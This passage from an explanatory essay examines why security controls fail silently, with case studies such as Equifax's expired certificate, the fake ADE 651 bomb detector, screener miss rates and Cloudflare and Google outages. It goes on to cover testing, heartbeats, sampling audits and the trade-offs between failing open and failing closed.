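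That still leaves a difference of more than six months. GAO relied largely on what Equifax officials told it, while the committee's staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees, so 19 months may be the better figure. GAO and the committee might also have meant different certificates. According to the committee, Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. By either account, the inspection stopped working long before the attackers arrived and was off for at least a year.

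When a control is tested regularly, a failure lasts on average half the interval between tests before someone finds it. A failure of 12 to 19 months is therefore about what you would expect if checks happened every two to three years. One case is weak evidence for a rate, but the checks that Equifax called routine had evidently not covered this certificate for a long time.

Two other empty results misled Equifax. The company scanned its network for the software flaw a week after it became known, but the scan missed it on the dispute website. After the breach, Equifax wrongly concluded that one of the attackers' queries had returned no data. Correcting that mistake added about 2.5 million people to the 143 million it had first announced.

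The system logs had recorded the attackers' commands all along, but nothing prompted anyone to read them before July 29. Equifax later used those logs to reconstruct the theft.

### A failed scan with a success message

A control that has failed sometimes reports success, which is worse for the operator than silence. In a support thread (TQ, 2021) for a packaged version of the ClamAV virus scanner on Unraid, an operating system for home file servers, one user said that scans were failing with a critical error while notifications kept reporting that the scan had completed and found no infections. The user called these false reports "the worst thing about this bug".

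The package ran ClamAV with an option that lists only infected files. A scan that usually took half an hour or less had been running for about eight hours when the user checked its log and found nothing after the start. With the option off, the log showed memory errors for one large video after another, while the small images stored beside them were marked "OK".

The user found the fault by reading the log, where the error kept repeating. The notifications could not have revealed it. Infected files are presumably rare in a home film collection, so a working scan would also normally report "no infections", and years of such reports would be hardly any evidence that the scan worked. The commit guard described earlier also printed an error that nobody noticed at the time, but it didn't send a message reporting success.

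### A bomb detector that detected nothing

Alerts don't prove that a control is healthy either, as the ADE 651 shows. *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (Hendawi, 2016) describes how soldiers at Baghdad's checkpoints pointed this gun-shaped device at passing vehicles for nearly a decade. If its antenna moved to point at a vehicle, the device had supposedly found a possible bomb.

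In May 2013 a London court sentenced James McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud for selling fake explosives detectors. The judge described them in *R -v- James McCormick* (Hone, 2013) as crude plastic parts with a disconnected antenna, no better than chance at detecting explosives. Each device cost less than $50 to make and was modelled on a failed American golf ball detector. McCormick's company sold more than 7,000 of them, to Iraq and elsewhere, for between $2,500 and $30,000 each.

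Yet the soldiers believed in it. Hone blamed McCormick's salesmanship and fraudulent advertising, but daily use would not have corrected the impression. Suppose the antenna swung towards 5% of vehicles at random, one vehicle in 100,000 carried a bomb, and a soldier checked 500 vehicles a day (all three figures are invented). The soldier would see 25 alarms a day, enough to make the device seem to be working. It would pass the other 475 vehicles, nearly always correctly. A vehicle carrying a bomb would arrive about once every 200 days, and the device would pass it 95% of the time. The bomb would then explode somewhere else, and the soldier might never learn which checkpoint it had come through.

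Counting alerts can therefore show that a control is running, but not that it can tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. A useless detector flags both at the same rate, here 5%. Checking for this requires some inputs already known to be harmful and others known to be harmless.

A row of checkpoints doesn't help if they all use the same device. On July 3, 2016, a minibus carrying a 250 kg bomb travelled about 50 km from Diyala province to a shopping district in Baghdad. *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast*, Dawn's version of the same report, says the minibus would have met at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of them probably using the wand. Six independent detectors that each caught half of all bombs would together have missed only one in 64. Six of the invented wands would have had a 26% chance of stopping the minibus, the same as for any other vehicle.

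The interior minister, Mohammed Ghabban, called the checkpoints "absolutely useless". DW's *Iraqi interior minister quits* reports that the prime minister ordered the security forces to remove the devices after the bombing, but that the devices were reportedly still in use in Baghdad the next morning.

Missing evidence only partly explains why the wands stayed in use. American and British commanders had dismissed them when Iraqi forces first began using them, and an earlier prime minister had ordered an investigation. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq in 2010, and McCormick was convicted three years before the bombing. Anyone who wanted to know whether the wands worked could have found out by then. The order to remove them also called for a new look at corrupt deals in their purchase, which suggests that corruption may be another reason they stayed.

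Hone accepted that Iraqi checkpoints also used other detection devices and that nobody could prove the wand had caused any specific death. He was still satisfied that it had "in all probability" contributed to deaths and injuries.

### Human screeners and rare targets

Human inspectors can also start passing too much, even when their equipment works. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

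Later studies have repeatedly found the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite miss rates that rose from 10% to 30–40% when only the frequency of targets changed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and lists trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards among those affected.

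In the best evidence from real work, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single batch, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workload than in the batch. Since the cases were identical, difficult images cannot explain the difference.

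*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure alone doesn't show how much of the problem comes from weapons being rare and how much from poor equipment or well-hidden weapons.

Most researchers attribute the effect to a change in the threshold for raising an alarm, and much less to a loss of ability to see the target. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of danger, measured as a number. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a weapon average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The screener raises an alarm above some threshold. These figures are chosen to reproduce the 7% and 30% in Wolfe's experiment, for 1,000 bags of which 10 contain a weapon:

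| Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% (0.7 of 10) | 66 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 30% (3 of 10) | about 6 | 99% |

The screener with the higher threshold misses more than four times as many weapons but makes far fewer mistakes overall. The queue moves faster and passengers complain less. A manager who judged staff by accuracy or complaints would prefer this screener. Only a count of missed weapons would show the problem, and nobody keeps one.

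Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became more reluctant to raise an alarm when they were told after each answer whether it was right. In one study on road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with this feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that no target was there, and people learn to expect none. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead began to count more things as targets.

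Real screeners get neither version, because they learn within minutes that a bag they stopped was harmless but may never learn that they passed a weapon. That should push them further towards passing bags, though an experiment that gives feedback on every answer is an imperfect guide to their job. The effect also appears in radiologists, so it at least isn't confined to the laboratory.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets. If they are right, many misses happen because the searcher hardly checked the image, rather than because they made a cautious decision about a doubtful one. The result may not carry over to professionals,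 since the participants came from the general population and even a 10% rate is far higher than that of weapons at an airport. The cause of the misses affects the remedy, because asking staff to raise more alarms will not help when nobody is really looking at the bag.

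## Testing and monitoring a control so that its silence means something

Because weapons are rare in passengers' bags, airports use software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag, then gives the screener feedback on whether they caught it. This technique, called threat image projection, makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. It also gives the airport a count of misses, which real traffic doesn't provide.

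In a known-bad test, an operator sends a harmless input that the control should block and checks whether it does. One who relies on real attacks may wait months for evidence that a control works, but a known-bad test can provide some in minutes.

### Tests with a known answer

Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they catch too few of the projected threat images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of these images. They asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were, and about a third looked unrealistic. Some guns or bombs seemed to pass through another object, while others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images projected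 onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those projected onto bags.

Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons that screeners would catch. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

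The software adds the image of the weapon after the X-ray machine has scanned the bag, so the test covers the screener but not the machine. If the machine produced poor images of real guns, the scores might not show it.

Virus scanners can be tested with the standard EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character program that most scanners treat as a virus because their makers agreed that they should. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

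The test has to take the same route as real inputs. Copying the test file into a folder on the mail server may show that the scanner works, but not that the server sends mail to it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, offers a web page that tests the whole route for downloads. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* explains that the browser starts downloading the test file as soon as it opens the page. If the file arrives, the scanner is misconfigured or does not support the test. The equivalent test for a mail gateway is to send the test file from an outside account to each of the company's mail servers, including any added later.

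A tester should also try different forms of the EICAR test file. EICAR supplies it in a zip archive and in an archive inside another archive, to show whether a scanner opens them. The tester could add an encrypted archive and one over the scanner's size limit. If those get through, the scanner may be working as designed, but the tester now knows that it lets through archives it does not inspect.

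Tests that use known-bad inputs also need harmless ones, because a gateway that blocked all mail would pass a test made only of bad inputs. Driving ten vehicles with hidden explosives and ten without through a Baghdad checkpoint would probably have shown in a morning that the ADE 651 bomb detector did not work.

### What a passed test proves

The main objection to known-bad tests is that a control may recognise the test and nothing else. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) accepts this about the EICAR file, which shows only that a conforming scanner is installed and "awake", not that it detects any real virus. The scanner looks for a fixed text, so one with a virus database several years old could still pass.

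A well-known test can help an attacker. The original definition of the EICAR test file specified only how the file had to begin. A worm then appeared that began with the same text, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR and the scanner makers changed the definition to limit what could follow that text.

Tests also affect what vendors build. AMTSO recalls that some reviewers compared scanners using Rosenthal's Virus Simulator. They wrongly assumed that a scanner that detects a virus should also detect an imitation of it. Vendors had to add detection for the imitations or lose marks. Adding it improved their scores without making anyone safer, as Goodhart's law would predict.

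The same problem affects detection rules, which search logs or network traffic for signs of an attack and raise an alert, usually without blocking anything. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that writes such rules. The test for each rule used a log entry built from the rule's own first keyword, so a pass showed only that the test setup worked. The paper acknowledges this and treats the rate of false alarms on ordinary log entries as the more meaningful result.

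A held-out test is harder to tune for because the people building the control cannot see it. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) measured the difference this makes by having 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, write rules for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic. Participants could check their rules against a few recordings of traffic, while the researchers kept others hidden. In one task, they saw only one recording out of 24.

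Most participants wrote rules that passed the visible tests, but over all the tests, the average participant's rules caught only 37% to 52% of the attacks in the three main tasks. Three professionals did little better than the students. All the participants knew there were hidden tests, but only about half submitted more rules after passing the visible ones, and most of those who did so did not improve.

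Some rules matched no attacks because they checked traffic in the wrong direction or had a small bug in a pattern. A few of these still scored 100% on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because they raised no alerts and the study counted 0 divided by 0 as 100%.

Held-out tests become less reliable if developers keep using the results to choose between versions. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions of a control that all catch 80% of attacks, and tries each on the same 100 hidden attacks. By luck, the scores will vary by about 4 points either way, and the best will be around 87%. The vendor will pick that version, expecting it to catch 87% of new attacks, but it will catch 80%. Fresh tests avoid this problem, but someone has to keep producing them.

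Varying the tests also helps, but only for the things the tester thinks to vary. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests, for example, never varied the field that later caused the crash. Hidden tests have a similar limit, because they usually come from attacks that somebody has already noticed.

A passing test result also goes out of date when the control changes. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced 6,859 rules in two public collections and found that maintainers had changed what the rule matches in about 56% of them.

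Many of these changes narrow a rule. When a rule raises too many false alarms, somebody often adds an exclusion, for example to ignore a backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, one of the two collections. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The method misidentified some exclusions, but probably too few to explain why additions outnumbered withdrawals by more than five to one.

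A detection rule that misses attacks because of an exclusion still raises alerts in other cases, so its alert count may look normal. The best time to test the rule is just after somebody adds the exclusion, with a harmless imitation of an attack that resembles the excluded program.

### Heartbeats

A known-bad test gives no information about what happens between tests. A heartbeat is a signal that a working system sends at short, regular intervals, so a missing signal raises the alarm. An alert whose condition is always true can serve as a heartbeat. It fires every minute and sends a message to a separate service, which calls somebody if five minutes pass without a message. The service should run on different equipment, because otherwise one power cut could stop both.

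A heartbeat quickly reveals a crashed machine or a broken connection between the control and the people who watch it, failures that ordinary alerts can miss. Suppose an alert fires when the gateway logs more than 100 scanning errors in an hour. If the gateway stops sending logs, the monitoring tool has no count to compare with 100. A tool that treats the missing count as zero will show "OK", much as the broken commit guard treated a missing list of patterns as an empty one. A tool with a separate "no data" state will show that something is wrong, but somebody still has to configure that state to raise an alarm.

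Evidence on how often logs go missing comes mainly from companies that sell a remedy. The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* links half of detection rule failures in 2025 to problems with collecting logs. The figure comes from simulated attacks, and the article promotes tools for running them.

A heartbeat shows that a control is running and can report, but not that it is inspecting anything. Equifax's inspection device might have kept sending heartbeats throughout the breach, because the expired certificate only stopped it from reading encrypted traffic.

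An operator can make a heartbeat more useful by turning it into a known-bad test. A script sends the EICAR file through the gateway every hour, and the separate service raises an alarm if the gateway doesn't report blocking it. Staff will probably want to hide these 24 extra alerts a day. The filter that hides them should match only the script's exact messages, or it could also hide a real attack that resembles them.

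### Reconciling counts

An operator can also compare the number of inputs that arrived with the number the control judged. For example, a second mail gateway (again with invented figures) receives 1,000,000 messages a day. It judges 962,000 clean, blocks 3,000, and delivers 35,000 without scanning them.

| | Report with two categories | Report with three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 997,000 | 962,000 |
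| Blocked | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Never scanned | not shown | 35,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two-category report calculates clean messages by subtracting blocked messages from the total, so it always adds up. To find the gap, the operator needs separate counts from the mail server and the scanner. Here the server received 1,000,000 messages and the scanner returned 965,000 verdicts, which leaves 35,000 to explain.

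This method finds inputs that skipped the control, which a known-bad test finds only if it takes the same route. It can also find checks that timed out. For instance, a company that uses Microsoft's content filter could count the responses that carry the "not filtered" error and compare that number with the total.

Matching totals can still hide a gap. If the scanner checks 1,000 messages twice after a restart and misses another 1,000, the totals still match. Comparing message IDs would reveal the gap. The operator should also count the messages delivered to inboxes, because mail arriving through a forgotten server may be missing from both other counts.

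The comparison is reliable only if the control accurately reports what it checked. An oversized file that ClamAV reports as "OK" would count as scanned, and so would a long web request that a firewall read only in part. The administrator has to make the control report these cases separately before anyone can count them.

### The share of unrecognised inputs

An operator who counts unrecognised inputs can watch how the count changes. Suppose the attackers in the earlier model of repeated attempts send their 10,000 messages per round to the gateway from the first section, which also receives 990,000 ordinary messages. The gateway cannot read 19,600 of the ordinary messages or any of the attacks it does not recognise.

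| Round | Attacks blocked | Unreadable share of all mail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,310 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6,746 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1,037 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 58 | 3.0% |

The rise in unreadable mail is a sign that attacks have not really declined, but it is easy to miss because a large supplier could cause the same rise by starting to encrypt its invoices.

Counting unreadable messages in smaller groups makes the change clearer. If 2,000 of the ordinary unreadable messages come from first-time senders, and the attackers use a new address each time, the count for that group rises from 2,200 to about 11,900. A handful of carefully targeted messages would still be too few to notice.

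Trained classifiers don't have a category for unrecognised inputs, so their operators need another way to detect them. For the naive Bayes filter, they could measure the share of words in a message that were missing from the training data. A low confidence score is a poorer signal, since guard models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar formats.

### Random audits and the rule of three

None of these methods finds harmful messages that the gateway scanned in full and wrongly classified as clean. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the messages it let through.

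Suppose a reviewer checks n passed messages and all of them are harmless. If a proportion p of all passed messages is harmful, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p
so p ≈ 3/n
```

By the rule of three, an operator who sees 300 harmless messages in a row can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of passed messages are harmful. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

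The gateway from the first section passes 989,510 messages a day, so 1% would be about 9,900 harmful ones. Since it blocks 9,500 harmful messages, its catch rate could be as low as 49%. If 3,000 sampled messages were all harmless, the limits would improve to about 990 harmful messages passed and a catch rate of 91%. The gateway actually passes 500 harmful messages and catches 95%, so a sample of 3,000 would probably contain one or two. Finding them would be more useful than a limit, because staff could see how they got through.

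The rule is almost useless for rare threats. Suppose the gateway passes one carefully targeted message a day. A sample of 3,000 messages will almost certainly contain nothing harmful, but under the rule that result still allows for up to 990 harmful messages in the day's mail. To have a 95% chance of finding the one harmful message, reviewers would have to read 95% of the day's mail.

Reviewers are more likely to find harmful messages if they sample where the gap is likely to be. A random sample of 300 from all the messages that passed would have a 14% chance of including a harmful one. A random sample of 300 from the unreadable messages, 2% of which are harmful, would have a 99.8% chance. But reviewers would have to open the unreadable messages, which may mean asking recipients for passwords.

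The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful message they see, but they may be subject to the low-prevalence effect too. If they miss 30%, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. Adding some known-bad messages to the sample would show how many they miss.

Statisticians have criticised the rule for ignoring prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such knowledge is especially valuable when the sample contains no events. An operator with good reason to believe that fewer than one in 1,000 passed messages is harmful learns very little from 300 harmless ones.

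*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose an operator divides the mail into ten equal classes, checks 300 messages in each and finds none harmful. The limit for each class is 1%, so averaging them gives 1% for all mail. But the 3,000 messages together support a limit of 0.1%.

### Broken rules and quiet ones

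*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied about 130,000 detection rules at a company that monitors hundreds of networks for its clients. More than 110,000 of the rules, or 85%, had never raised an alert, while 0.5% accounted for over 80% of the alerts. The 85% may be too high, because the alert records end in mid-2018 but the rule records continue until 2021, so some of the rules may not have existed when the alerts were recorded.

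*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) found even more silence at two organisations. Only 791 of about 281,000 rules raised an alert in 390 days. That total counts each version of a rule separately and excludes rules meant only for background information.

A rule that stayed silent in these studies is not necessarily broken, because many rules look for one specific threat that may never appear on a given network. Over the same 390 days, the organisations had 42 security incidents, ten of which were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. Deleting old rules because they are quiet would therefore be risky.

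A rule can also be correct but receive none of the traffic it is meant to examine. More than 70% of the rules examined web traffic, but at the larger organisation over 90% of the monitored traffic consisted of DNS requests, which look up the addresses of websites and other services. A test of those rules on recorded web traffic could succeed even if the sensor never receives such traffic in operation, which is another reason to send test traffic along the route that real traffic takes.

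CardinalOps, a company that sells software for managing detection rules, estimates how many are broken by examining those in SIEM systems, which collect logs from across an organisation and search them for signs of attack. BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk* (2021) reported that CardinalOps found 25% of rules were broken and would never fire. The figure was 15% the next year, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks* (2022), and then 12%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. CardinalOps itself gave 18% for 2024, and BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reported 13%.

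CardinalOps benefits from reporting a high number, and the changes from year to year may reflect which organisations it examined. Its figures are still the most direct evidence available. The causes it reports are plausible, and the most common are logs that never arrive and rules that search for a field the logs do not contain. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) notes that a syntactically correct rule can still have such faults, so the software may accept it without an error.

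Broken rules may also stay in place longer than working ones. *Alert Alchemy*, based on interviews with 17 professionals, found that teams use the number of alerts and false positives to guide how they manage their rules, so a rule that never fires may get no attention. Teams would find many of these faults before an attack if they routinely checked that each rule's log source has sent data recently and that the data contains the fields the rule searches.

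## What blocking by default costs, and when passing is the better choice

An operator who finds a silent gap can close it by blocking everything the control cannot assess. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, this kept the catch rate at 95%, while passing those inputs let it fall to almost zero. But the model did not count the harmless inputs that blocking also stops, and sometimes these matter far more than the attacks.

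The case for failing open is strongest when the control itself breaks. The control then recognises no inputs, nearly all of them are harmless, and blocking them takes down the service the control was meant to protect. Google and Cloudflare both had outages of this kind in 2025, and both promised to fail open more often.

### The Google Cloud outage

Requests to Google's cloud services go through a system called Service Control. Among other things, it checks that the sender has permission and is within its quota, the limit on how much one customer may use. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout depends on Google, reproduces Google's full report on the outage on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

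On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On June 12, such a change introduced a policy with blank fields by mistake, and Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

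Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new checks within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database. Google's status page was also down, so Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud.

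Service Control failed closed because a crashed program cannot approve requests, and customers got errors even if they were well below their quotas. Nothing in Google's report suggests that anyone chose to block requests when a policy had a blank field.

### Quotas and permissions

Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts and make it fail open, so that it could still serve requests if "a corresponding check fails". This design is sensible for quotas. In *Rate Limiting*, Google Cloud already told services that use these checks to accept all requests if the quota system is unavailable, because most customers should not normally reach their limits. If the check is down for an hour, a few customers may use more than their share, but the problem mostly ends when the check returns.

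Google also tests whether services follow this guidance by having Service Control regularly return a small number of deliberate errors. A service that wrongly depends on the quota check will then show the fault on an ordinary day. Unlike a known-bad test, these errors show what happens when the control fails.

Failing open on quotas still carries some risk, because quotas protect services from overload. Anyone who can disable the quota check could flood the service, so a cruder limit built into the service itself might be a useful backup.

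Permission checks are different. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* lists other things Service Control can verify, including the sender's identity, their permission to use a particular resource, and whether anyone has flagged the account for abuse. If these checks failed open, a stranger might be able to read or delete a customer's files, and restoring the checks afterwards would not undo that. The page doesn't tell services to fail open, but it says an approved request gets an empty response, so a program that carelessly treated a missing response as an empty one would fail open by accident.

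Google's general advice is less careful. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* lets a service fail open or closed when it cannot reach Service Control, without distinguishing quotas from permissions. It also tells services to pass on an error when Service Control returns error 500, but the quota guidance is to ignore that error. A developer who reads only one of these pages could easily build the wrong behaviour.

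It is unclear which checks the promise to fail open covers. Failing open is reasonably safe for quotas but would be reckless for permissions. Isolating the checks from each other may matter more, because a system can pass requests without a quota check and still enforce permissions only if the permission check keeps running when the quota check crashes.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can use the scores to block bots. Every few minutes, Cloudflare regenerates a file that lists the features the model uses. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200.

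The oversized file exceeded this limit. Cloudflare (2025) described the consequences in a report on the same day:

| Part of Cloudflare | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the software that handles web traffic | Crashed | Visitors got error pages |
| Old version of the same software | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Rules against bots blocked many harmless visitors |
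| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Could not authenticate most users | New logins failed, but existing sessions kept working |
| Email Security | Lost a source of information about senders | Mail arrived as usual, with less accurate spam detection |

Failing closed was right for Access, since letting in people it could not identify would have defeated its purpose. Email Security passed more than it should have, but Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers. The error pages are much harder to justify, because they shut everyone out to preserve a check for bots.

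The old software's zeros were defaults that looked like real scores, like the 1% that a naive Bayes filter gives a message full of unknown words. Customers who did not use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing.

The main outage lasted from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC. The database sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack.

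A second outage on December 5 affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. It began when Cloudflare tried to protect sites built with React by making its firewall read more of each request, as described earlier. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off, which triggered an old bug that returned errors to visitors. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that applying a security patch is a trade-off between security and reliability, like the choice between failing open and failing closed.

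In its report on the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) said it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software will log the error and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks later, says the network should have let traffic through with "a passable classification" when the bot module failed.

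If the software gives an unchecked request a passable score, customers cannot tell from the score that the check never happened, which creates a silent gap. Passing the request with no score keeps the site online and leaves evidence of the failure.

Cloudflare had finished this work by May 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), its systems now keep using the last good configuration where they can, which it calls "fail stale". If there is none, the software fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than no service. For Bot Management, Cloudflare reverts to the old file and fails open only if that file is unavailable. A list of features from an hour ago is probably almost as good as a new one. But a system could run on an old file for months without anyone noticing, so it needs an alarm for the file's age, like ClamAV's virus database check, which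 is off by default.

Failing closed can also lock out the people who have to make repairs. Cloudflare's own access controls kept some engineers from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare check that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill.

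Venafi, a security company, had a similar problem when it upgraded a group of machines it rented from Google. A policy check that had to approve changes stopped responding. Without its approval, the upgrade could not make a routine change and kept failing its health checks. The system then began destroying and recreating the machines in a loop, which cut off everyone who used them.

These cases are good evidence that failing closed can do a lot of harm, but not of how often it is the wrong choice, because they come from outage reports, and outages are hard to miss. If Service Control had passed every request for two hours, there might have been no report. Companies that learn mainly from their incidents will therefore tend to move towards failing open, even where it does more harm.

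### Web browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers failed open on purpose for years. A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can tell it has reached the real site. If somebody steals the key, the site's owner can ask the certificate authority that issued the certificate to revoke it before it expires. A browser can check for revocation using a system called OCSP, in which it asks the authority's server whether the certificate is still good.

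Sometimes the revocation server does not answer. Rejecting the certificate in that case is called hard-fail, and accepting it is called soft-fail. All the major browsers chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google developer who worked on Chrome, gave the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Many hotel Wi-Fi networks, for example, have a secure login page but block every other site, including the revocation server, until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser would reject the login page, and the guest could never get online. Hard-fail would also have let anyone who took down a certificate authority's server make many of the websites with its certificates unreachable.

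But soft-fail hardly ever stops an attacker. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (Langley, ImperialViolet, 2012) compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A stolen certificate is useful only to somebody who can intercept traffic between the browser and the website, such as the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or a government that controls a country's cables. Such an attacker can also block the browser's request to the revocation server, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

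Some attackers control only the website's end of the connection and cannot block the browser's revocation check, but they can still get around it. Websites may send browsers a signed statement that their certificate is good, and an attacker can keep using one from before the revocation until it expires a few days later. An attacker who controls the site can also obtain new certificates, because authorities often verify ownership by checking for a specific page on the site.

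Online revocation checks slowed down browsing for every user. A successful check took a median of about 0.3 seconds and a mean of nearly a second, and it revealed to the certificate authority which site the user was visiting. Chrome stopped making these checks in most cases and instead received a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker has to block an online check only during the attack, but has to block updates to the list continuously from the moment of revocation.

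GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* accuses Chrome of trading security for speed. GRC, a small American software company, also showed that Chrome's list left out many revocations, and Langley agreed that it was incomplete. GRC's best argument, which ImperialViolet (2014) paraphrases, is that a browser may download an authority's whole revocation list on a safe network and still have it when an attack comes. This could work only if the browser happened to fetch the right list between the revocation and the attack.

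Langley accepted that soft-fail is useful for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a malicious program usually doesn't control the recipient's network, so they can't block the check. Soft-fail can therefore stop many attacks in these cases, even though it is nearly useless in a browser.

Online checks have since lost much of their role. Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates, handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the peak. It turned off the service on August 6, 2025, mainly to protect privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Ristić (2025) suggests that this deadline may have pushed Mozilla to finish its own replacement for OCSP in Firefox, described in Mozilla's *CRLite*. Firefox keeps a compact record of all revocations on the user's machine, so it doesn't have to decide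 what to do when a server doesn't respond. Mozilla says the record needs only 300 KB of updates a day.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Let's Encrypt issues most of its certificates for 90 days, and according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, industry rules will set a maximum of 47 days from March 15, 2029. It also offers 160-hour certificates, so a stolen key is useful for less than a week even if nobody revokes the certificate, but Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default.

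Expiry fails closed, since a certificate stops working unless somebody renews it. The burden of dealing with a failure moves from the browser's users to the website's owner, who has to keep automatic renewal working. Unlike a browser in a hotel, the owner has days to fix a problem before anything is blocked.

### Machines that refuse their operators

Saltzer and Schroeder treated refusal as the safe outcome of a mistake. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this depends on the unstated assumption that people use the system to get information. If a computer refuses to show Alice a file, she still has whatever she had before she asked, so in Massacci's view the refusal can't make things worse.

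But people also use software to control cars, aircraft and heating. They usually ask for control to override what the machine is doing. If the software blocks the request, the machine carries on, and it may be out of control for the person inside even though the software detects no fault.

Massacci's first example is from Lappeenranta in Finland, where attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The heaters could not reach their server, so they kept rebooting to try again, and the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week before somebody disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. If the software had also refused manual access, restoring the heat might have taken longer.

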